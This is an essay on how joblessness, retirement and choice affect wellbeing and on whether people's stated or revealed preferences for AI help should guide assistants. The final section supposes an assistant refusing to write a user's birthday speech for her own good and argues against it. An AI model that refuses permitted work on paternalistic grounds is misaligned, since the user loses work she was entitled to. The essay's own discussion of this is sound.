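### Unemployed people and retired people

Unemployed and retired people fare very differently, although neither group goes to work. Losing a job usually makes people less satisfied with their lives and harms their mental health, beyond the effects of lost income. In a Danish study of plant closures, people who lost their jobs were 79% more likely to die in that year, and still 11% more likely to die 20 years later. Denmark has generous welfare, so poverty alone seems unlikely to explain this.

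Unemployed people's day-to-day feelings may be much less affected. Some studies have found that on average they are in about as good a mood as people with jobs, although they are considerably less satisfied with their lives. The explanation is that many people don't enjoy their work much, and unemployed people can spend those hours on things they like better. A hedonist who looked only at the daily moods would say that unemployment did them little harm. Someone who thinks people should get what they want from life would take the dissatisfaction more seriously, since these people want jobs and don't have them. (Hedonists would still have to count the mental illness and the years of life lost.)

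In large US surveys, more than 90% of retired people say they are satisfied. One study followed people through retirement and found that wellbeing changed little for about 70%, fell and then recovered for 25%, and steadily improved for 5%. It found no group that stayed worse off, but it included only people who had lived for about eight years after retiring, and the unhappiest may have died sooner.

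Retirement can be bad for people in ways they may not notice. Researchers who compared countries with different retirement policies found that early retirement caused a significant decline in mental abilities, and later studies found the same within the US and the UK. Retired people also report a slightly weaker sense of purpose on average, though it often grows stronger for people who leave physically hard jobs with little autonomy. Objective-list theorists, who think some things are good for people whether or not they enjoy them, might therefore say that someone who retires loses something valuable even if she loves being retired.

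Retired people can make up for some of this by volunteering. Older people who volunteer tend to be healthier and to have more sense of purpose. Researchers have found benefits from just one hour a week, with only small gains beyond two, and the benefits are greater when people feel appreciated. Most of these studies can't rule out that healthy, purposeful people are keener to volunteer, but they suggest that people may need far less than a 40-hour week to get what they value in a job.

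### The importance of choice

Chan and colleagues think choice explains much of the difference between the two groups. Unemployed people are looking for work and can't find it, whereas most retired people chose to stop. But between 20% and 30% of retired people feel they were forced out, for instance by illness or redundancy. If Chan and colleagues are right, these people should resemble the unemployed, and they do. They report worse physical and mental health than people who retired voluntarily, even after researchers adjust for health, income and type of job.

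In one study of mothers with and without jobs, a mother's wellbeing similarly depended most on whether her situation matched what she wanted, rather than on whether she worked. Mothers who stayed at home but wanted a job did worst, even compared with those who worked mainly because they needed the money and would have preferred to be at home.

That last comparison suggests that something besides choice matters. Neither group had the arrangement it wanted, so if only choice mattered, we might expect both to do equally badly. The working mothers may have done better because of the money or because of Jahoda's latent benefits.

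The effect of choice is also hard to isolate in these studies, because forced retirement isn't randomly assigned. People who retire by choice have usually saved for it and thought of things to do. People who are miserable in retirement may also decide in hindsight that they never had a choice. Still, the same pattern appears in several countries and in quite different groups, so these explanations probably don't account for all of it.

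For Joan, this means that being offered an income is very different from having her job taken away. If she could keep her payroll job but chooses to leave it for her novel, she is most like someone who retires by choice. She is more like someone forced out if an AI system takes over the payroll and she receives the same income as compensation, and she may do worse as a result.

### Living among people who work

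Other people's expectations also affect how people feel about not working. In a German study, unemployed people who were still looking for a job became significantly more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement age and became retired instead, although their income and daily routine hardly changed. A wider European study found a 23% decrease in depression when people passed the early retirement age. The difference was that nobody expected these people to have a job any more. Choice can't easily explain the improvement, since they never got the jobs they wanted.

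In Britain, unemployment harms people's wellbeing less when their partner, others in their household or many people of the same sex in their region are unemployed too. The regional difference appears even though jobs are harder to find where unemployment is high. Across 29 studies, unemployment was linked to larger losses of wellbeing in countries where people are more strongly expected to work.

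These findings somewhat support the idea that people learn to value work because their society requires it. If AI took nearly everyone's job, the shame of not having one might fade, but if it took only some people's jobs, those people would probably still feel that they ought to be working like everyone else.

In some groups, hardly anyone expected to work for a living. Asterisk's *After Work, We'll Have Each Other* gives the example of 18th-century aristocrats, who didn't see work as a source of meaning either. But some of them governed, and they could look down on people who worked for a living. It is hard to say how they would have felt if everyone had been an aristocrat.

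Governments in the Gulf states have provided for their citizens largely by giving them jobs. In 2001, most of these states employed more than 60% of their working citizens, and the United Arab Emirates employed about 90%. In Arab countries generally, government employees report being happier than private-sector employees, and many young people in the Gulf have preferred to stay unemployed until a government job came up. These jobs offered good pay, security and a light workload, so we can't tell how much people valued the work itself. They may mostly have liked having the status of a job without much effort.

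### How far these cases apply to AI

Unlike a lottery winner, who owns her money, someone living on what AI produces might depend on a government or a company to keep paying her. She may be happy to be provided for and still be in a weak position if the provider changes the terms. Chan and colleagues illustrate this risk with spouses who depend on a partner's earnings. When couples over 50 divorce, women's standard of living falls by 45% on average and men's by 21%, partly because women are more likely to have given up paid work to raise children. In the Gulf, some governments cut subsidies after the oil price fell in the 2010s, and often responded to protests by restricting civic freedoms.

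Retired people have usually worked for decades and may feel they have earned a rest. A 25-year-old who has never had a job might not feel that way, and could have another 60 years to fill. None of the studies of retirement or lottery prizes shows how people would live if they had never expected to support themselves.

Finally, all these people have lost only the need to earn, and machines haven't taken over most of the other things they do. A retired accountant who drives people to hospital appointments knows that someone might miss an appointment if she didn't turn up. If driverless cars took them instead, she could still go along for company, but her passengers wouldn't need her to drive. Volunteering might then do her less good, especially if she valued being appreciated. A retired man who grows tomatoes would be much less affected, because he could already buy cheaper ones in a shop.

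## When what people say and what they choose disagree

What workers told Jacobs about leaving their jobs is hard to compare with what lottery winners did, because the two groups faced different offers. With AI, researchers can make a closer comparison by asking people whether they would want its help with a task, then watching what people do when given the task and a chatbot.

### With a chatbot on the screen

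Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, gave 498 American adults four short tasks each, with an optional chatbot on the page. The tasks ranged from adding 27 and 56 to writing a five-sentence review of a water bottle. A separate group read the tasks and said whether they would prefer to do them alone or with AI. That group chose AI for 33% of the tasks, but the people who did the tasks used it for 47%. For the easier tasks, the figures were 20% and 38%. On five of the tasks, including the sum, an average of 2.3% said they would want AI, but between 21% and 54% used it.

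Different people made the predictions and did the tasks, so nobody in this experiment contradicted themselves. The researchers also counted anyone who typed a single prompt as using AI, even if they were only curious or checking an answer. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that people turn to AI more readily than they expect to.

They may do so because they overestimate how much it helps. In a second experiment, one group predicted how much time and effort the tasks would take, and another group did them. The researchers randomly chose who in the second group had to use AI.

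| | Without AI | With AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted time | 99.0 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 55.7 seconds |
| Actual time | 93.7 seconds | 86.2 seconds | 7.5 seconds |
| Predicted effort (seven-point scale) | 2.66 | 1.76 | 0.90 |
| Actual effort (seven-point scale) | 2.36 | 1.74 | 0.62 |

The actual saving of 7.5 seconds was small enough that it could have been due to chance. On the easier tasks, AI made people about ten seconds slower, since pasting a question into a chatbot can take longer than answering it yourself.

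Yu and colleagues call this use of AI inefficient, but the last row of the table complicates that. People with AI did report less effort, although they saved less than others had predicted. Someone who dislikes effort could sensibly use AI for a task even if it saved her no time. (In the experiments where people chose for themselves, those who used AI reported slightly more effort than those who didn't, but they may have been the ones who found the tasks harder.)

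A third experiment tested whether experience corrects the mistake. People first did two tasks, either with AI or alone, and then chose how to do two more easy ones. Those who started with AI used it for 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who started alone, and were less inclined to agree that working alone was faster. The later tasks followed immediately, so people may have just continued the way they started. The experiment also doesn't show whether the effect lasts until the next day.

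People may also keep using AI because working without it feels duller afterwards. *AI can immediately boost worker productivity* (Braun, 2025) describes experiments by Wu and colleagues in which about 3,500 people did writing tasks such as a Facebook post, an email or a colleague's performance review. Some used ChatGPT for the first task but not the second, while others did both alone. Those who went from ChatGPT to working alone reported an 11% fall in intrinsic motivation and a 20% rise in boredom. Someone who used AI for one letter and found the next one dull might therefore use AI for that one too, and an observer who saw only the second choice could conclude that they had always disliked writing letters. This is a guess, because Wu's participants couldn't choose to use AI for the second task.

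### Reasons people give for wanting help

People can also misjudge why they want AI's help. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) showed 50 office workers pairs of invented situations in which they had to answer an email, and asked which reply they would rather have AI draft. The 16 situations differed in how urgent the reply was, how much effort it would take, how important the sender was, and whether the request was routine. Effort had a correlation of 0.597 with how strongly people preferred AI's help, while urgency had a correlation of about zero. Yet when the researchers asked people to rank the four features by how much they had mattered, urgency came first.

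People ranked urgency and effort almost equally, with average ranks of 2.06 and 2.18 on a scale where 1 is the most important, so Lai and colleagues overstate the result when they call this a complete inversion. People mentioned urgency in 20% of the reasons they gave during the task and in 66% of their answers afterwards, but the later answers covered nearly three times as many themes, which could account for most of the rise. The situations were also imaginary, so even the "choices" were statements about what people would do.

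The result is still plausible. An urgent email may need only a "yes", which Joan can type herself, while a long reply to five departments is a nuisance even if she has a week to write it. The researchers suggest that people emphasise deadlines partly because wanting help with a deadline sounds more professional than wanting to avoid hard thinking.

*Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues, 2026) examines how much weight people give to someone else's enjoyment. Participants played managers who assigned each project to either an AI system or a human worker, knowing how accurate each would be and how much the worker would enjoy the project compared with her other work. From the choices of 200 people, the researchers estimated that 3.5 points of enjoyment made up for one point of accuracy.

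Suppose an AI system would get 95% of the payroll right and Joan would get 85% right. By this estimate, the average manager would be as likely to choose Joan as the AI only if she enjoyed the payroll about 35 points more than her other work, on a scale that goes up to 100. The managers gave more weight to sparing a worker a task she disliked than to letting her keep one she enjoyed. For them, 3.0 points of dislike counted as much as one point of accuracy, while it took 4.1 points of enjoyment to count as much. This fits the part of the third view about chores better than the part about pursuits.

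With another 600 people, the researchers also varied how much depended on the project. It took 3.0 points of enjoyment to offset the loss of a point of accuracy when the stakes were low, and 6.1 when they were high. People therefore seem to think enjoyment matters, though less when others need the result. But none of these managers faced the consequences of the errors, so their choices have some of the same weaknesses as survey answers.

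### The case for going by choices

In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed studying consumers through what they buy, without any theory of what goes on in their minds. If Joan buys apples when she could have had pears for the same money, she reveals that she prefers apples. Defenders of this approach often argue that people can say they want something without giving anything up for it. Joan could easily tell everyone at a party that she is writing a novel, but getting up at six to write it means giving up an hour's sleep. By this standard, one month of writing the book is better evidence that she wants to write it than fifteen years of meaning to.

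Choices can also express things that people find hard to describe. Joan may know which of two opening sentences she prefers without being able to say why.

But a choice shows what someone wants only if we know what they believed about their options. Yu's participants used a chatbot that saved them no time, but they chose it because they wanted to be quick and believed it would help. Researchers could correct this kind of mistake fairly easily by telling people how long the tasks really take and letting them choose again. Choices are harder to interpret when people would make them differently if they made them earlier, or if others made them too.

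### Present bias

Suppose Joan has to give a speech at her brother's birthday dinner tomorrow. Writing it herself would take 6 units of effort today and bring her 10 units of benefit tomorrow, when her brother is touched and she is proud. Using AI would take only 1 unit of effort, to read through the draft, but bring her only 4 units of benefit. Because Joan has present bias, she values anything later half as much as what happens now.

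| | Planned a week ahead | On the day she has to write it |
|---|---|---|
| Joan writes it | ½ × (10 − 6) = 2 | ½ × 10 − 6 = −1 |
| AI writes it | ½ × (4 − 1) = 1.5 | ½ × 4 − 1 = 1 |

A week ahead, Joan plans to write the speech herself. When the day comes to write it, she asks AI to do it. Neither speech has changed, but the effort now counts in full, while the dinner is still a day away and counts for half. With these numbers, even a much weaker bias could make her switch to AI, as long as later amounts counted for less than five-sixths of their full value.

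Before AI, Joan might have stuck to her plan. Suppose the embarrassment of standing up with nothing to say would be −4 for her tomorrow. That counts as −2 today, which is worse than the −1 for writing the speech, so she would reluctantly write it. AI lets her avoid both the work and the embarrassment, so it can change what present-biased people do even if they care about effort exactly as much as before.

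Experimental evidence suggests that people are present-biased about effort. In *Working over Time* (2015), the economists Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger had people divide tedious computer work between different days, then decide again when the first day arrived. Participants showed considerably more present bias about this work than about money. The experiment didn't test work they might enjoy once they had started, such as writing a speech or a novel.

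### Telling temptation from a change of mind

Joan could have asked AI for other reasons. She might have learned on Thursday that her brother hates long speeches, or she might never have meant to write one and only said she would because it sounded nice. We could try to tell these reasons apart by offering her a *commitment*, something that restricts her later choices. For example, a week before the dinner, we could offer to block her from using AI on the day.

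| Why she used AI on the day | Would she have wanted the block a week earlier? |
|---|---|
| She is present-biased and knows it | Yes |
| She is present-biased but expects to keep to her plan | No |
| She learned something new about her brother | No |
| She never meant to write the speech | No |

If Joan knows her own weakness, the block is worth 0.5 to her, because it gets her the speech she values at 2 instead of the one she values at 1.5. If she thinks she might have a good reason to change her mind, she will want to be able to. So a "yes" is good evidence that she expects to be tempted, but we learn much less from a "no".

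Even accepting an offer can be a misleading sign of what someone wants. Mariana Carrera and colleagues (2022) offered people some contracts that penalised them for going to the gym too little, and others that penalised them for going too much. About half the people who accepted a contract to go more also accepted one to go less. They can't all have understood what they were committing to, and some may have accepted whatever the researchers offered.

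It is also unclear whether the plan should count for more than the choice. Economists often side with the plan, because a week ahead Joan doesn't give the effort or the pride extra weight for being immediate. But she also isn't tired then, and if she regularly makes plans on Sunday that she hates on Thursday, she may be underestimating how unpleasant the work is. The formula sets the effort of writing the speech at 6, and she may be better able to judge whether that is right when she sits down to write it.

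### Paying for everyone to stop

People can also choose something only because others have chosen it. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) found that US college students who used TikTok would need $55 on average to give it up for four weeks while other students kept using it. But they would pay $24 on average to have the accounts of all participating students at their university closed, including their own. 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have paid something for all participants to stop.

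The two answers are consistent because they compare using TikTok with different alternatives. Suppose a student values a campus without TikTok at $0. If she would pay $24 for such a campus, then using TikTok along with everyone else is worth −$24 to her. If she would need to be paid $55 to be the only one who leaves, then leaving alone is worth −24 − 55 = −$79. She therefore stays, even though she would rather TikTok didn't exist. An economist who saw only that she needed $55 to leave would wrongly conclude that TikTok made her better off.

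Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) also report in *Product market traps in social media* that the average payment to get rid of TikTok rises to $43 when students who don't use it are included. Users who wished a platform didn't exist most often said they stayed because they feared missing out. When the experiment was repeated with map apps, students on average wanted to keep them, so the result doesn't just reflect a dislike of phones.

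The exact amounts are uncertain. Only 57% of the students who started the TikTok survey joined the deactivation study, and they may have been unusually fed up with TikTok. The researchers said they would close everyone's accounts only if they recruited two-thirds of the students at the university, and the Instagram users put the chance of this at about 45%.

Some pressure to use AI may work the same way. Some workers in Elon University's October poll said they used language models partly because they felt they had to keep up. This isn't enough to show that they are in a trap, because someone who uses AI to keep up with her colleagues may also be glad it exists. Researchers could test this by asking freelance writers Bursztyn's two questions. If a writer would have to be paid $500 to give up AI for a month on her own, but would pay $100 to have every writer in her field, including her, give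 it up, she would be in the same position as the students.

The answers would probably depend on what people use AI for. Using it for a tax return is like using a map app, because it helps Joan just as much if nobody else has it, and her neighbours lose nothing when she uses it. Using it to write romance novels is more like using TikTok, because a novelist who is losing readers to faster rivals may start using AI while wishing that nobody could. A trap like this for producers can still benefit buyers. If all the novelists stopped using AI, readers might have fewer books to choose from and pay more for them.

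### Praise for hard work

Survey answers could also be misleading, because people admire effort and that could affect what they say. *The Moralization of Effort* (2023), by the psychologist Jared Celniker and colleagues, found that people judged harder workers as more moral, even when the extra work produced nothing. The results were similar in the United States, South Korea and France.

Azim Shariff, one of the researchers, illustrates this with a hospital clerk who types up doctors' notes. The hospital buys software that can do the job just as well, but has to pay the clerk until his contract ends whether he works or not. People consider him more moral if he keeps typing than if he goes home, although no patient or doctor benefits.

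People who know that others think this way have a reason to exaggerate how much they want to do for themselves. They may also judge themselves by the same standard. About half of the AI users in Elon's survey said they sometimes feel lazy, which suggests that they do. So if a survey asks people whether they would let AI write a birthday speech for their brother, some may say no because saying yes sounds lazy or unloving. This would make the first and third views look more popular than they are. At a company that rewards employees for using AI, the bias could go in the opposite direction.

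People would have less reason to impress others in an anonymous survey, though they would still want to think well of themselves. But a statement can make the speaker look good and still be true. Joan may say she wants to write the speech herself because she thinks a good sister would, and she may also want to be that sort of sister. In that case we learn something true about her from her answer, even if she asks AI for a draft on the night.

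### Wanting to want something

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described this kind of conflict in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). A *first-order desire* is a desire to do or have something, such as Joan's desire to let AI write the speech. A *second-order desire* is a desire about one's own desires, such as Joan's wish that she felt like writing it herself.

Frankfurt's main example is a drug addict who hates his addiction. He wants to take the drug and also wants to stop, and he wants to act on the desire to stop. Frankfurt contrasts him with an addict who is happy to be addicted and one who doesn't care which desire he acts on. All three take the drug, so someone who watched only their choices would conclude that they wanted the same thing.

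Joan's reflective preference depends on which desire she wants to act on, not merely on which desires she wishes she had. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and would like to feel the craving for a drug so that he can understand his patients, but has no wish to take it. Joan might similarly want to feel an urge to write because she imagines that real novelists feel one, while being content to spend the evening watching television.

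It isn't obvious that we should defer to second-order desires. Gary Watson objected in 1975 that they are just more desires, and that a person could have third-order desires about them too. They can also come from other people. If one of Russell's peasants wished he were keener to plough, he might have stopped wishing it once he understood who had taught him to. Joan's wish to be someone who writes her own speeches would be more convincing if she still had it after thinking about why she admires such people.

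### Using more than one kind of evidence

*How Are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi, Laibson and Madrian, 2008) distinguishes the preferences that would explain a person's choices from those that represent her actual interests. It lists five conditions under which the two are especially likely to differ, all of which can arise when people use AI.

| Condition | Example |
|---|---|
| People accept whatever happens by default | Joan's email program fills in a reply before she has typed anything |
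| The choice is complicated | She can't tell how much of her own wording a rewrite will keep |
| They have little experience | She has never given a speech that AI wrote |
| Somebody is marketing to them | The company that sells the AI advertises how much time it saves |
| Costs and benefits come at different times | She does the writing today and gives the speech tomorrow |

They suggest that economists keep using choices as evidence, but give more weight to those people make actively and with enough experience to have settled on something. Economists can then compare these choices with what people say they want and with what better-informed people choose.

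We could switch off the automatic replies for Joan, tell her how much time AI actually saves, and have her give two speeches she wrote and two that AI wrote. Then we could ask her how she wants to write her next speech, once a week before the dinner and again on the day. If her answers matched, we would have good reason to believe them, and if not, we would at least know that the timing mattered.

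The weakness of this plan is that it relies on experience. Beshears and colleagues mainly had savings in mind, where people can learn from their mistakes without becoming very different people. After using AI for two tasks, Yu's participants became more likely to use it and less accurate in estimating how much time it saved. By the time Joan has enough practice with AI to make an informed choice, she may also have lost the habit of writing.

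### What an AI assistant should infer

An assistant that acts for Joan also has to decide whether to go by what she tells it or by what she does. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) compared the two by having 267 people choose between lotteries 13 times and then write instructions telling an AI system how to choose for them. For each person, one copy of the system received the choices and another received the instructions, and both predicted what the person would pick in 13 new pairs of lotteries.

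The copy given the person's choices was right 74% of the time, compared with 71% for the copy given their instructions. Just two past choices were as useful as the instructions. The main problem seems to be that people find instructions hard to write, because instructions written by an AI system worked about as well as the choices. Choices worked better for about half the people, instructions worked better for a quarter, and the two worked equally well for the rest. When people had to pick which copy would act for them, they chose the more accurate one no more often than chance.

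This is a good reason for an assistant to look at what people do as well as what they say. But the experiment tested how well the system predicted people's later choices, so it doesn't show that people would want those choices on reflection. If Joan has ordered takeaway four nights in a row, an assistant that learned from this would probably be right to predict a fifth order. But she wishes she cooked more, so it's less clear that the assistant should place that order before she gets home.

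The AI researcher Joel Lehman made a broader case against learning from behaviour alone in *Machine Love* (2023). He argued the software that picks what to show people often gives them what they want in the moment and treats every extra minute they spend on it as proof that they benefit. He illustrated this with a simulated character who wanders a grid looking for places that meet its needs, such as shelter and company. In one version, he added places that attract the character strongly but satisfy its need for company only slowly, as social media might for someone lonely. The simulation makes his argument clearer but isn't evidence for it, because he decided in advance what the character needed.

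Lehman proposed that AI should instead support people's growth. He borrowed the psychologist Erich Fromm's idea of love as a skill, which includes caring for someone, responding to them, knowing them and respecting their autonomy. Under this approach, an assistant might ask Joan questions about her brother to help her start the speech.

Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that looking for one fixed set of preferences is a mistake. They describe preferences as having layers, from passing urges through practical goals to a person's identity and values, and cite evidence that each layer can change. For example, people often come to value an option more after choosing it, especially if they had no strong preference before. An assistant that drafts Joan's letters for a year may therefore help create the preference it seems to satisfy. Kanwal and Tran want designers to take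 responsibility for this influence and to limit it to changes that people would endorse on reflection and that don't come from manipulation.

This handles the problem of experience better than a plan that treats Joan's later choices as showing what she really wants. But it leaves open whether she has to endorse the change before or after it happens. She might be horrified, before she starts using AI, at the idea of no longer writing letters, but be pleased a year later to have the time. If she also talks things over with the assistant, it could influence how she thinks about the change as well as her habits.

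### The worry about paternalism

An assistant that tries to serve Joan's deeper wishes could easily become a nuisance, or worse. She is an adult, and if she asks for a speech, she may reasonably expect to get one without discussing her personal growth. The assistant could also be wrong about her deeper wishes. A company could describe almost any restriction as being for her own good, or almost any temptation as what she wants.

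An assistant that mistakenly refuses to write Joan's speech could leave her much worse off. Without present bias, the speech Joan writes is worth 10 − 6 = 4 to her and the AI's is worth 4 − 1 = 3. If she asks the AI only because she is tempted, a refusal gains her 1. But if she has had a terrible day and the effort of writing counts as 12 instead of 6, her own speech is worth −2 and the AI's is still worth 3, so she loses 5 from a refusal. Refusing would be better on average only if she had such a day less than one time in six, and the assistant usually can't know how her day has been.

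Joan can reduce this risk by making the rule herself. If she asks the assistant on Sunday not to write the speech for her, it is following her wishes when it hesitates on Thursday. But a complete block would still leave her stuck on the terrible day. A reminder would be safer because she could ignore it if she had a good reason, though she could also ignore it if she was only tempted.

Designers influence Joan even if they do nothing. More people will use a draft that appears automatically than one they have to ask for, and the company that decides this may earn more when they do. Asking Joan once what she wants to write herself would influence her less than guessing from her behaviour, as long as she could easily change her answer. If she had included her brother's speech, the assistant could remind her of that when she asked for a draft on Thursday night, then write it if she still wanted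 one.
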